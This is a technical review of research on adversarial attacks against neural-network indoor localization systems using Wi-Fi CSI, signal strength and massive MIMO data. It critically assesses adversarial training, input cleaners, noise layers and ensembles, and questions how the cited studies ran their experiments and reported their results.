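At the laboratory's training spots, the attack adds 1.61 metres to the undefended network's error, and adversarial training removes 1.38 metres of that. FGSM-AT's error at these spots does not exceed 0.81 metres at any attack budget. In the corridor, FGSM at ε = 1 reduces the undefended network's accuracy to 0.65, while FGSM-AT's accuracy is 0.88.

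MIM and PGD do more damage than FGSM. At ε = 1, MIM raises the undefended network's error to 2.36 metres at the laboratory's training spots and to 0.62 metres in the corridor, where FGSM raises it to 0.44 metres. Training against MIM and PGD also helps, but less. MIM-AT and PGD-AT improve accuracy at the laboratory's training spots by more than 0.25 on average over the undefended network.

On clean, unattacked data from the training locations, the three adversarially trained networks are about as accurate as the original.

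### Why the attack seems weaker at new spots

At new spots in the laboratory, FGSM adds only 0.33 metres to the undefended network's error, about a fifth of what it adds at the training spots. The increase is smaller because the network is already inaccurate at new spots, not because it is more robust there. Its average error for an unattacked device at a new spot is 2.28 metres, compared with 2.08 metres for an attacked device at a training spot.

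For example, suppose three training spots lie on a line at 0, 1.8 and 3.6 metres, and an attack always makes the network assign them probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. The estimated position is then 2.79 metres.

| Device | Clean probabilities | Clean error | Error under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first training spot, 0 m | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.22 m | 2.79 m | 2.57 m |
| At a new spot, 0.9 m | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 1.44 m | 1.89 m | 0.45 m |

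The network's output under attack is equally useless in both rows. The increase is much smaller in the second row because the network was already mostly wrong about that device without the attack.

The clean error in the laboratory is large for a single room. Wang and colleagues don't give the room's dimensions, but ResLoc's laboratory, in the same building and with the same spacing between spots, measured 6 by 9 metres. In a room of that size, always guessing the centre would give an average error of about 2.9 metres if devices were spread evenly over the floor. If the room AdvLoc was tested in was similar, AdvLoc's clean error was only about a fifth lower. ResLoc's average error was much lower, at 1.09 metres. It used a different network and averaged the outputs for many tensors from the same place, which reduces random errors.

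The attacks were also not designed to cause large distance errors. FGSM raises the cross-entropy loss for a given label, but a new spot has no label. If the attack uses the label of a neighbouring training spot, the network becomes less confident in that training spot, and the estimate may move towards another one that is just as close to the device. An attacker seeking large distance errors could instead follow the gradient of the distance between the estimated and true positions. The small increases in error at new spots therefore don't show how much error a perturbation of the same size could cause there.

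FGSM-AT keeps the error at new laboratory spots within about 0.04 metres of the clean value. The attack adds only 0.33 metres without this training, so the defence removes most of the attack's effect but reduces the error by only about 0.29 metres, in a system that is already off by more than two metres.

Wang and colleagues report that neither MIM-AT nor PGD-AT effectively removed the error that the stronger attacks caused at new spots in the laboratory. In the corridor, both networks reduced the error at new spots, and MIM-AT performed about as well under attack as the original network did without an attack. A device in use is usually away from the training spots, so the laboratory result is the more worrying one for deployment.

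### Reflections, depth and the difference between the two rooms

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the corridor and the laboratory to multipath. In the corridor, the direct path dominates and the network can easily tell the fingerprints of different spots apart, so attacks have less effect and adversarial training works better. In the laboratory, each measurement mixes many paths, which makes the network easier to mislead. A new spot adds difficulty because its fingerprint belongs to none of the classes the network has learned.

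This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate multipath, because the corridor and the laboratory also differ in shape and access point position. Multipath alone also can't explain why FGSM-AT succeeded at the new laboratory spots while MIM-AT and PGD-AT failed, since the reflections were the same for all three networks. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to MIM and PGD being stronger attacks.

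Their tests of a second, shallower network make the explanation less convincing, because they indicate that easily distinguished fingerprints are not enough to make a network robust. This network has three convolutional layers, with 16 feature maps each and filters of 8 × 8, 6 × 6 and 5 × 5. It classified every clean recording from the corridor correctly, so the fingerprints there were easy to distinguish. But its accuracy fell sharply at ε = 0.2 and was zero under FGSM, MIM and PGD at ε = 0.3. In the same corridor, ResNet-18 kept its accuracy above 0.6 even at ε = 1.

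In the laboratory, all three attacks reduced the shallow network's accuracy to below 0.1 at ε = 0.4. Adversarial training restored some of its accuracy in both the laboratory and the corridor, though never above 0.85 in the corridor. The choice of attack used for training made little difference.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a network's complexity and depth determine its robustness, but they compared only two networks, which differ in much more than depth. Experiments on photographs partially support the idea. Kurakin and colleagues varied the width of an image classifier from half to twice its usual size and found that adversarially trained versions became more robust as they grew, with some exceptions under iterative attacks. Without adversarial training, a medium-sized network was the most robust.

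ResNet-18 may also have looked robust because FGSM, MIM and PGD had trouble finding harmful perturbations for it. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner found some that reduced its accuracy in the corridor to 0.13 or less. Wang and colleagues don't report the size of those perturbations, so we can't tell whether they were within the same budget. If none of them changed any value by more than 1, the other three attacks missed harmful perturbations that were available to them at ε = 1.

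### What the flat accuracy curve could mean

FGSM-AT's accuracy at the laboratory's training spots hardly changes with the strength of the attack. It stays above 0.74 at every attack budget and is 0.80 at the largest, ε = 1. Wang and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the defence works.

Under an ideal attack, accuracy could never rise with ε, because every perturbation allowed at ε = 0.5 is also allowed at ε = 1. The accuracy under the best possible attack at ε = 1 can therefore be no higher than the lowest point of the curve at any smaller ε. FGSM always changes the inputs by the full ε rather than searching all the allowed perturbations, and on a curved loss such a long step can overshoot the harmful region. This alone may explain a slight rise in the curve.

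The training method could also explain why the curve is flat. Given Kurakin and colleagues' experience with a fixed training ε, a curve that stays flat from 0.1 to 1 would be surprising for a network trained at a single value. Wang and colleagues may have varied ε during training, or trained a separate network for each ε, in which case each point on the curve shows a network tested at the ε it was trained on.

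More troublingly, the FGSM perturbations may have leaked the correct labels to the network. The table shows this label leaking in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments on photographs. They trained and tested one network with FGSM, and another with the one-step attack towards the least likely label, which doesn't use the true label.

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
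|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, with label leaking | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Towards least likely label, without leaking | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

Both curves are nearly flat across the budgets, so flatness alone is not evidence of leaking. But only leaking raised accuracy under attack above clean accuracy. FGSM-AT's accuracy under attack, 0.74 to 0.80, is below its clean accuracy of about 0.9, so its results look more like the second row.

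This doesn't rule out leaking on a smaller scale. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the handwritten-digit classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues' original work and found that it leaked labels too, at most 79 out of 10,000. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

The results at new spots suggest that strong label leaking is unlikely, though this inference depends on how the attack chose its labels. If the attack used the label of a neighbouring training spot and FGSM-AT could infer that label from the perturbation, the attack would help it find the device. Because the clean error was as large as 2.28 metres, this help should have reduced the error noticeably, but the error stayed about the same and was slightly higher at ε = 1. Repeating the attack with the label the network itself predicts, as Kurakin and colleagues recommend, would test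 for leaking directly.

Catastrophic overfitting is harder to rule out, because the network would still seem robust if it were tested only with FGSM. According to *SORA* (2026), resistance to PGD can disappear within a few epochs (passes through the training data).

This has happened with networks in the same family as AdvLoc's. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on photographs with FGSM ended up with almost no resistance to PGD. According to *SORA*, earlier work showed that starting FGSM from a random point can prevent this collapse, but the FGSM formula Wang and colleagues give for AdvLoc has no random start.

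The collapse does not always happen. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a comparison network trained with FGSM collapsed in one of three runs that differed only in their random seed. In the other two, it kept an accuracy of 49.34% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. FGSM-AT may well have avoided collapse too, but Wang and colleagues do not report how results vary across repeated training runs, so even a good result from one network would not show that the method is reliable.

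*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, before a collapse, a few of the perturbations generated during training already lower the loss they should raise. A developer could count such cases while training a localization network to look for early signs of collapse with little extra compute. Running PGD or MIM, with enough steps, against FGSM-AT is a more decisive test.

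Without that test, the results don't establish that FGSM-AT is the best of the three networks. It had the highest accuracy under attack, but it was also tested against the weakest attack. MIM-AT might do better than FGSM-AT if both were tested against MIM.

### Attacks that were not used in training

DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the spatial transformation attack each reduced accuracy to 0.13 or less at the corridor's training spots, and from 0.9 to below 0.065 in the laboratory. In the laboratory, DeepFool caused the largest distance errors of all the attacks. In the corridor, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner raised the error at new spots to more than 2 metres, compared with an average of 1.52 metres under FGSM.

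These results show that ResNet-18 is vulnerable to the attacks tested. They don't establish whether training on FGSM, MIM or PGD would have helped against unseen attacks, because neither the text nor the figure captions mention an adversarially trained network in these tests. The results may all come from the undefended network.

Wang and colleagues state that an adversarially trained network remains vulnerable to other types of attack, citing Kurakin and colleagues. Kurakin and colleagues found that training on one-step attacks gave no protection against iterative ones, although training on any one-step method improved resistance to all the other one-step methods they tried. They did not test DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner or spatial transformations. The statement may well be true of AdvLoc, but the evidence cited for it comes from experiments on photographs.

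Even with the right network, accuracy would be a poor measure of robustness to DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, since neither attack has a fixed perturbation budget. It would be more useful to compare the sizes of their perturbations with and without adversarial training.

The spatial transformation attack has a different problem because its rotations mix time and frequency, the two axes of each table. A shift along the time axis alone is much more realistic, since it resembles starting the recording a few packets later. Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for rotations and shifts, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from changes that a real recording could contain.

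They recommend developing training that accounts for several types of attack. Others have tried to clean the input before it reaches the localization network. *Secure Indoor Localization Against Adversarial Attacks Using DCGAN* (2025) uses a generative network to remove perturbations from CSI and reports good accuracy under two white-box attacks and one black-box attack.

Han and colleagues tried adversarial training against a physical attack, in which someone moves a household object a few centimetres to change how the signals travel. They trained four localization systems on CSI altered by this attack, then tested them against the same attack. The average error under attack fell only from 3.57 to 2.85 metres, which they attribute to having too few adversarial samples. A physical attack can therefore remain harmful even when the developer has trained the system against it.

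### Attacking through a substitute

In the black-box tests, the attacker cannot see the weights of ResNet-18 and trains a ResNet-50 to imitate it. The obvious way to do this is to send the target a very large number of inputs and record its answers, but the operator could easily notice. Wang and colleagues therefore used Jacobian-based data augmentation, which chooses the inputs more carefully:

1. The attacker collects a small set of tensors and asks the target network to label them.
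2. The attacker trains the substitute on these tensors and labels.
3. For each tensor x, the attacker creates a new one,

 x′ = x + β · sign(J[O(x)])

4. The attacker asks the target to label the new tensors, adds them to the set, and trains the substitute again.

Here O(x) is the label the target gave to x, J[O(x)] is the slope of the substitute's output for that label with respect to each input value, and β sets the length of the step. The formula resembles FGSM, but it generates informative queries for the target. It changes each tensor in the direction to which the substitute's output is most sensitive, and the target's labels for the changed tensors then show whether the substitute's predictions there are correct.

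Each round at most doubles the set, so an attacker who starts with 100 tensors has up to 3,200 after five rounds and has made one query for each.

In the laboratory, FGSM, MIM and PGD perturbations prepared on the substitute model greatly increased the target model's error at the training spots. At new spots, the largest increase was about 0.25 metres, under FGSM at ε = 1. In the corridor, the error rose by at most about 0.3 metres at the training spots and hardly changed at new ones. Wang and colleagues call the added error at new laboratory spots negligible compared with that from white-box attacks, and conclude that the corridor network is robust enough against black-box attacks.

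Their white-box figures suggest that hiding the network's weights gave little protection against FGSM. At new laboratory spots, FGSM added 0.33 metres of error when the attacker had full knowledge of the network, and the black-box attack added about three quarters as much. At the corridor's training spots, white-box FGSM added at most 0.32 metres, almost the same as the black-box maximum. The errors were small in both cases because FGSM had limited effect at these places even with full knowledge of the network.

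The DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and spatial transformation attacks weakened more. In every case, they caused smaller errors through the substitute than in the white-box setting, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the differences between ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. This is unsurprising for DeepFool, which stops as soon as the substitute's prediction changes. Its perturbation may be slightly too small to cross the target's decision boundary if that boundary is further away.

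FGSM's relatively good performance also fits earlier results. Kurakin and colleagues generated adversarial photographs using one image classifier and tested them on a second copy trained from a different random initialization. Of the FGSM photographs that fooled the first copy, 56% also fooled the second, compared with 46% for iterative FGSM and 13% for an iterative attack aimed at the least likely label.

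Again, the text does not mention FGSM-AT, MIM-AT or PGD-AT in the black-box results. A transferred attack would have been a particularly useful test of FGSM-AT because it does not depend on the defended network's gradients. If perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had harmed FGSM-AT more than white-box FGSM did, this would have been strong evidence that FGSM-AT's gradients were misleading.

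## Signal-strength fingerprints: adversarial training beside other defences

The AdvLoc paper reports tests of each adversarially trained network only against the attack used to train it. For fingerprints made of received signal strength (RSSI), other researchers have tested adversarially trained networks against attacks not used in training, and one group has also tested with real rogue transmitters. Other defences for RSSI clean the fingerprint before it enters the network, add noise inside the network, or combine several networks.

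### Two decibels on a university campus

To their knowledge, Patil and colleagues were the first to attack neural networks that locate devices by RSSI. They used UJIIndoorLoc, a campus dataset that more than 20 people recorded with 25 devices. They split 19,937 records into training (70%) and validation (30%) data, and tested on 1,111 later records.

The table compares their three attacks at ε = 0.02, or about two decibels per reading. They show test accuracy under PGD only as a curve.

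| Attack | Floor accuracy, validation | Floor accuracy, test | Position error, validation | Position error, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.81 | 7.62 m | 11.83 m |
| FGSM | 0.093 | 0.059 | 168.72 m | 170.41 m |
| MIM | 0.072 | 0.067 | 208.63 m | 204.63 m |
| PGD | 0.072 | – | 211.27 m | 207.70 m |

On the test data, FGSM appears to harm the floor classifier slightly more than MIM does, but the gap is about nine records out of 1,111, and both accuracies are below random guessing. The attacks differ more clearly in position error, to which MIM and PGD add about 35 to 40 metres more than FGSM.

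These errors are far larger than any measured for AdvLoc, partly because a campus is larger than a room. Another reason is that the position network's loss is the squared error of its coordinates, so an attack that raises the loss pushes the estimate directly away from the device, whereas an attack on AdvLoc could only make the correct label less likely. The position network's linear output also allows estimates outside the campus.

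The attack may be less realistic than its small budget suggests. When a phone can't detect an access point, the dataset records a reading of about −109 decibel-milliwatts, and FGSM can change these readings too. Malware on the phone could do this easily, but an attacker with a transmitter would have to imitate hundreds of distant access points at once, each at a precisely chosen faint level.

### What a rogue access point can change

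Unlike Patil and colleagues, Gufran, Anandathirtha and Pasricha tested several defences in *SENTINEL* (2024). They considered an attacker who sets up rogue access points inside the building. In their main scenario, the evil twin attack, a device blocks a legitimate access point and broadcasts in its place, using the same network name and hardware address. A phone scanning for signals then records the rogue device's signal strength under the real access point's name.

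Their second scenario is a man-in-the-middle attack that uses ARP spoofing to redirect data packets within a network. This is less convincing, because redirecting packets does not change the signal strength a phone measures from an access point.

Gufran and colleagues call both attacks "gray-box", since a rogue access point needs little information about the localization system. But they simulate the attacks by applying FGSM, PGD and MIM to the network's own loss, as in a white-box attack, so the simulated attacker knows much more than the one they describe.

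The simulation has two settings. The budget ε ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 in testing, and φ is the percentage of access points under attack. They give the usual range of readings as −100 to 0 decibel-milliwatts. If the network's inputs run from 0 to 1 over this range, ε = 0.1 allows a change of 10 decibels, a factor of ten in power, and ε = 0.5 allows 50 decibels, a factor of 100,000. They cite Patil and colleagues in support of these budgets, but that study lists no ε above 0.09.

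With budgets this large, some errors are unavoidable whatever the defence. Suppose the fingerprints x and x′ of two spots differ by at most 2ε in every reading. The attacker can turn either of them into the midpoint

(x + x′) / 2

without exceeding the budget. The network then receives the same input from both spots and gives the same answer. If the spots are a distance d apart, the answer must be off by at least d/2 for one of them.

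At ε = 0.1, with every access point under attack, the attacker can make the readings at any two spots identical if they differ by no more than 20 decibels per access point. One 55-metre path in *SENTINEL* has a training spot every metre, so this probably applies to many neighbouring spots there. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can make every spot in the building give the same readings by setting them all to 0.5, so no network can do better than give one fixed answer. On a straight 55-metre path with devices spread evenly, the best fixed answer is the middle, which gives an average error of 13.75 metres.

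### One-step training against iterative attacks

SENTINEL treats the fingerprint as a grey image one pixel high and passes it to a capsule network. A capsule is a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector, which is meant to encode both the presence of a feature and its position. If s is the capsule's input, its output is

u = ‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²) · s / ‖s‖

This keeps the direction of s but reduces its length to below one, so a vector of length 3 shrinks to 0.9 and one of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.2. The last layer has a capsule for each training spot, and the system outputs the most probable spot.

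Gufran and colleagues trained four versions of the network. SENTINEL-NONE was trained only on clean data, while SENTINEL-FGSM, SENTINEL-PGD and SENTINEL-MIM were also trained on adversarial examples from the attack each is named after, with the clean and adversarial losses weighted equally. The perturbation budget in training was ε = 0.1 on all access points. The clean data were scarce, with five fingerprints per spot from a single device. They tested on eight devices in five buildings.

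They then ran all three attacks against all four versions. The table gives each version's average error at ε = 0.1 as a multiple of SENTINEL-FGSM's error under the same attack. SENTINEL-FGSM's absolute error may differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test attack | SENTINEL-FGSM | SENTINEL-PGD | SENTINEL-MIM | SENTINEL-NONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1.90 | 2.64 | 2.35 |
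| PGD | 1 | 1.69 | 2.40 | 2.75 |
| MIM | 1 | 1.67 | 2.15 | 2.71 |

SENTINEL-FGSM did best even against PGD and MIM attacks, which were not used in its training. It beat SENTINEL-PGD under PGD and SENTINEL-MIM under MIM. Under FGSM, SENTINEL-MIM did worse than the version without adversarial training.

This is nearly the reverse of what Kurakin and colleagues found with photographs, where one-step training gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. Gufran and colleagues' explanation is that the network overfits to the complex perturbations PGD and MIM produce, but can still generalise from FGSM's simpler ones.

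Part of the advantage comes from accuracy on clean data, where SENTINEL-FGSM also ranked first, followed by SENTINEL-PGD, SENTINEL-NONE and SENTINEL-MIM. Suppose one network has a clean error of 1 metre and another has 2.4 metres, and an attack adds 1 metre to each. The errors under attack are 2 and 3.4 metres, a ratio of 1.7, although the two networks resist the attack equally well. Isolating robustness would require comparing how much each version's error rises above its own clean error.

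Adversarial training may have helped on clean data mainly as data augmentation. With five fingerprints per spot from one device, the network has little chance to learn how readings vary, and the adversarial copies add some variation. SENTINEL-NONE was the least consistent version across the eight test devices.

The midpoint argument suggests why stronger training attacks could do harm. If ε = 0.1 is enough to make a fingerprint look like that of the next spot, a strong attack will find that perturbation, and the training program will label the result with the original spot. The network then has to learn contradictory labels for nearly identical inputs. FGSM is worse at finding such perturbations, so it would produce fewer contradictions. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for SENTINEL-MIM's poor clean accuracy, and training with a smaller ε would test it.

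The iterative attacks may well have been weaker than the standard attacks they are named after, too. Gufran and colleagues' printed formula for PGD divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking signs. If each step has length ε, then at ε = 0.1 PGD would need more than 14 steps to move a fingerprint as far as FGSM can in one, because an FGSM perturbation across 203 access points (the most they report at any one spot on the 55-metre path) has length 0.1 × √203, or about 1.42. They don't state how many steps PGD took. Their formula for MIM multiplies the previous fingerprint by the momentum factor, whereas Dong and colleagues multiply the previous gradients. If the program follows the printed formula, a factor below one would make all readings smaller at each step.

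The results for larger budgets strengthen this doubt. Above about ε = 0.2, the error of all three adversarially trained versions levelled off, and Gufran and colleagues conclude that they perform consistently however strong the perturbation. But at ε = 0.5, with all access points under attack and inputs from 0 to 1, an attacker can change every fingerprint to a uniform 0.5, which reduces any network to guessing. Either the networks were already guessing at ε = 0.2, or the simulated attacks missed the worst perturbations. One could check this by replacing the fingerprint from every location with the uniform one and measuring the network's error.

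### Raising the difficulty in stages

CALLOC, an earlier system by Gufran and Pasricha, also trains on FGSM examples but adds a curriculum that starts with easy examples and moves to harder ones. For RSSI, raising either ε or the number of access points changed makes an attack harder. CALLOC pairs the curriculum with an attention network, which learns how much weight to give each part of its input.

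A curriculum could plausibly help with contradictory labels, since the network learns to tell the spots apart before the perturbations make them harder to distinguish. It would not remove the limit derived in the midpoint argument, because that limit depends only on the fingerprints and the final budget.

Gufran and colleagues compared CALLOC with SENTINEL, AdvLoc and three systems without adversarial training (EdgeLoc, CNNLoc and VITAL). They simulated FGSM, PGD and MIM attacks at budgets up to 0.5. PGD and MIM were not used to train CALLOC or AdvLoc. The final column comes from their test with real rogue access points. Both columns give average errors as multiples of SENTINEL-FGSM's.

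| System | Adversarial training | Simulated attacks | Real rogue access points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL-FGSM | FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| SENTINEL-PGD | PGD | 1.47 | 1.51 |
| CALLOC | FGSM, in stages | 1.55 | 1.65 |
| AdvLoc | FGSM | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| SENTINEL-MIM | MIM | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| SENTINEL-NONE | None | 2.82 | 2.27 |
| EdgeLoc | None | 2.83 | 1.91 |
| CNNLoc | None | 3.13 | 2.34 |
| VITAL | None | 3.50 | 2.80 |

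Under simulated attack, every adversarially trained system did better than every system trained without it, although the networks have very different designs. EdgeLoc and SENTINEL-NONE are both capsule networks, and their errors were almost identical. This suggests that the capsules alone contributed little to robustness, and it is the best evidence so far that adversarial training reduces errors under attack for RSSI fingerprints.

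The curriculum seems to matter much less. CALLOC's error was about 8% lower than AdvLoc's under simulated attack and 2% lower with real rogues, and the attention network may account for some of the difference. The comparison is also not quite fair to AdvLoc, which was designed for tables of channel state information (CSI). Gufran and colleagues must have adapted it to lists of signal strengths, but they don't describe how.

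### Five impostors in real buildings

Tiku and Pasricha, from the same group, had earlier reported in *Overcoming Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning--based Indoor Localization Frameworks on Mobile Devices* that their secured network, S-CNNLOC, was up to ten times more resilient to malicious access points than the unsecured original.

*SENTINEL* introduces a new dataset, RSSRogueLoc. Over several weeks, the researchers collected test fingerprints at every spot with zero to five evil twins active, each a device impersonating one legitimate access point. None of the networks were trained on such data, so this is an unseen attack, and it reaches them over the air instead of through the input file.

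An evil twin also differs from the simulated attacks in training, which changed every reading by a limited amount. It can change one reading by much more, for example from −80 to −30 decibel-milliwatts if it is next to the phone, without affecting the rest. On a linear score with 203 equal weights of size m, changing all readings by 0.1 moves the score by 20.3m, while changing five readings by 0.5 moves it by only 2.5m. Five evil twins would be the greater danger only if the network relied heavily on the access points they imitate.

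Adversarial training can push a network in that direction, as it did with the two-reading classifier that came to depend almost entirely on one input. There is no sign of that in these results. With real rogues, SENTINEL-FGSM had less than half the error of SENTINEL-NONE, and the systems ranked similarly to how they did under simulated attack. One exception is EdgeLoc, which did better than SENTINEL-MIM despite having no adversarial training.

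The rogue devices attack without using gradients, so misleading gradients can't explain these results. This makes the results useful for judging SENTINEL-FGSM, whose success against PGD and MIM could be due to gradient masking. But nobody calculated which access points to imitate, where to put the devices or how strongly they should transmit to cause the largest error. The experiment measures how well a network tolerates a few wrong readings, and a deliberate attacker with the same five devices could do more damage. Differences in clean accuracy may again explain part of the gap, since the reported ratios compare total errors.

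### Cleaning the fingerprint first

Adversarial training changes the localization network. The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and put a second program, a cleaner, in front of it. If g is the cleaner and f is the localization network, the system outputs f(g(x)) for an input x.

The simplest cleaner is a filter that smooths out abrupt differences between readings. An autoencoder compresses the fingerprint into fewer numbers and rebuilds it, to try to remove the perturbation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce cleaned fingerprints and a discriminator to distinguish them from genuine clean ones. Training the two against each other pushes the generator to make its output realistic.

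*TransGAN-Based Secure Indoor Localization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes adv-LG, a GAN-based cleaner built from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It learns to map adversarial fingerprints to their clean originals. The abstract reports "significant advantages" over adversarial training, Gaussian smoothing and autoencoders in both classification and localization on two public datasets, UJIIndoorLoc and UTSIndoorLoc. The abstract does not give errors for individual attacks or state whether the attacker knew about the cleaner.

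That last point could decide the comparison. For example, a classifier with weights (2, −1) gives a fingerprint of (0.30, 0.20) from spot A a score of 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, which correctly identifies A. If the cleaner replaces both readings with their average, the clean score falls to 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the answer is still correct. The table shows what two attackers can do with ε = 0.3.

| Attacker | Altered fingerprint | Score without cleaner | Score with cleaner |
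|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know about the cleaner | (0.00, 0.50) | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| Knows about the cleaner | (0.00, −0.10) | 0.10 | −0.05 |

The first attacker lowers one reading and raises the other, so the cleaner's averaging cancels the attack completely. The second attacker has the same budget but follows the gradient of the whole system, so it lowers both readings and causes a wrong answer. Testing against only the first attacker would therefore make the cleaner look perfect.

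An attack on an adversarially trained network normally uses that network's gradients, so the attacker already takes the defence into account. If the attack on a cleaner uses only the gradients of f, it doesn't account for the cleaning step, and a comparison would favour the cleaner even if it were no more robust. An adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the whole defence, would remove this bias.

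The evidence for cleaning CSI has the same gap. The abstract of *Secure Indoor Localization Against Adversarial Attacks Using DCGAN* gives no figures for any of its three attacks. It describes two of them as "white-box" but does not specify whether the attacker knows both networks or only the one that computes the position.

Unseen attacks are also a problem for cleaning. When a cleaner learns from pairs of adversarial and clean fingerprints, someone has to choose the attack that produces the pairs, just as in adversarial training. The cleaner can't undo an attack that turns the fingerprints of two spots into the same midpoint, because there is no way to tell from the midpoint which spot was the original.

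A cleaner may also damage genuine fingerprints. It learns what clean data looked like during the survey, and a fingerprint recorded months later may differ because the building has changed. The cleaner could remove that difference as if it were an attack. UJIIndoorLoc's later test records are well suited to checking for this by comparing the clean error with and without the cleaner.

The extra network also uses energy when it runs on the phone, because it has to clean every fingerprint. *SPARK* (Gufran, 2025), a dissertation on indoor localization, treats energy efficiency on mobile devices as a basic requirement for every system. Adversarial training meets this requirement easily because its additional computation happens before deployment.

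### Noise inside the network

Zhang, Bao and He (2022), in *A fingerprint indoor localization method against adversarial sample attacks*, build the defence into the localization network. One layer of their system, AdvILoc, adds random noise based on differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much a small change in the input can alter the probabilities of different outputs. AdvILoc also uses dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and a penalty on the network's parameters.

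Such a noise layer is attractive because the developer doesn't have to choose a training attack. With enough noise relative to the permitted perturbation size, the limit holds for every perturbation within that size, however the attacker finds it. More noise also hides more of the real differences between neighbouring spots, which reduces accuracy. According to the abstract, AdvILoc is more robust than ordinary neural networks on two real RSSI datasets, without a loss of localization performance. The abstract contains no claim of a guaranteed limit and no comparison with adversarial training.

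### Several networks instead of one

Ensembles are used as a defence in the hope that a perturbation that misleads one network will not mislead the others. Suppose two linear classifiers read the same four signal strengths, one with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and the other with (1, −1, 1, −1). An FGSM attack on the first lowers every reading by ε, which reduces its score by 4ε. The second classifier's score doesn't change, because the effects cancel out.

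An attacker who knows both classifiers can attack their average, which has weights (1, 0, 1, 0). Lowering the first and third readings by ε reduces both scores by 2ε, half the effect of a white-box attack on the first classifier alone. The second classifier looked immune to the transferred attack, so tests with transferred perturbations can make an ensemble seem much more robust than it is.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) present EDEAD in *High-robustness integrated adversarial training method for fingerprint-based indoor localization systems*. The method trains an ensemble on augmented data, uses data distillation to improve the quality of those data, and stops training early to save time. An additional loss term aligns the sub-models' gradients so that the sub-models should respond consistently to attacks while remaining different from one another. This is meant to make adversarial examples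 transfer less easily between positioning models.

The abstract compares EDEAD with GAL and DVERGE, two existing methods for training robust ensembles. Under strong black-box attacks, EDEAD improved positioning accuracy by 70.6% over GAL and 28.3% over DVERGE. It also took 30.6% less time than GAL and 26.1% less than DVERGE. The abstract doesn't make clear whether the accuracy gains are relative or in percentage points. If they are in percentage points, GAL's accuracy under attack was at most 29.4%. The abstract also doesn't name the attacks or report a white-box test, which would show how much protection remains when the attacker knows all the sub-models.

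A second ensemble has much weaker evidence behind it. Goswami, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Ensemble Kolmogorov Arnold Networks for Enhancing Indoor Wi-Fi Positioning*, average the coordinates from two networks, one that they trained on clean data and one that they call adversarially trained:

ŷ = (1 − λ) · ŷ_base + λ · ŷ_robust

They choose λ by trying different values on validation data. The error of such an average can never exceed the larger of the two networks' errors.

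Goswami and colleagues train their networks on random distortions rather than adversarial examples in the usual sense. They represent spoofing by adding Gaussian noise to the signal strengths, and signal manipulation by multiplying each reading by a random factor. They don't use a gradient or any other method to search for harmful changes, and they test the networks on the same two kinds of distortion. Their data come from eight access points. With that many readings, random shifts of ±ε typically change a linear score with equal weights about a third as much as FGSM does.

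Even against random noise, the benefit is small. Under simulated spoofing, the average error was 2.07 metres for the base network, 2.03 for the supposedly robust one and 2.01 for the ensemble. Under signal manipulation, the errors were 2.05, 2.00 and 1.975 metres. Goswami and colleagues describe the robust network's improvement as about 10%, but in these figures it is about 2%.

The detailed results are also surprisingly regular. All three networks have an error of exactly 1.9 metres at the lowest noise level. Under spoofing, the base network's error rises by exactly 0.016 metres at each of the next 25 levels. Errors measured under random noise would normally scatter around a trend, so these 26 values look more like interpolations between two measurements than separate measurements.

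## Positioning from cellular antenna arrays: networks that output coordinates

AdvLoc's estimate is an average of surveyed positions, so an attack can't push it outside the area those positions enclose. A network that outputs coordinates has no such limit unless its designer adds one. Boora, Wang and Mao (2022), in *Robust Massive MIMO Localization Using Neural ODE in Adversarial Environments*, tested adversarial training on two such networks, which locate a phone from the signals a cellular base station receives. Adversarial training removed most of the error their attacks caused, but the remaining error was many times the error without an attack.

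### Angles and delays as an image

A massive MIMO base station (short for "multiple-input multiple-output") has a large array of antennas. A phone's signal reaches the array along several paths, each with its own angle, delay and strength. The base station measures channel state information (CSI) for every antenna and subcarrier, which gives a matrix H with one row per antenna and one column per subcarrier. Two Fourier transforms, U and V, convert the antenna axis into angles and the subcarrier axis into delays:

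I = |Uᴴ H V|

Uᴴ is the conjugate transpose of U, and the bars mean the absolute value of each entry. The result is an image called an angle-delay profile, which is mostly dark, with a bright patch for each group of paths.

These images suit a neural network because they change gradually as the phone moves. Hejazi, Vuckovic and Rahnavard (2021), in *DyLoc*, showed that if the phone moves a short distance d and the paths stay the same, each path's delay changes by at most d divided by the speed of light. The angles also shift only slightly.

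Boora and colleagues used DeepMIMO, a public dataset of radio paths simulated by ray tracing. Their outdoor scene has two crossing streets and a 64-antenna base station. The indoor scene has a 10 × 11 metre conference room, its hallways and a 32-antenna base station. The outdoor signal has a bandwidth of only 10 MHz, so one column of the image covers about 30 metres of path length, compared with 0.6 metres indoors, where the bandwidth is 500 MHz.

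### A convolutional network and a neural ODE

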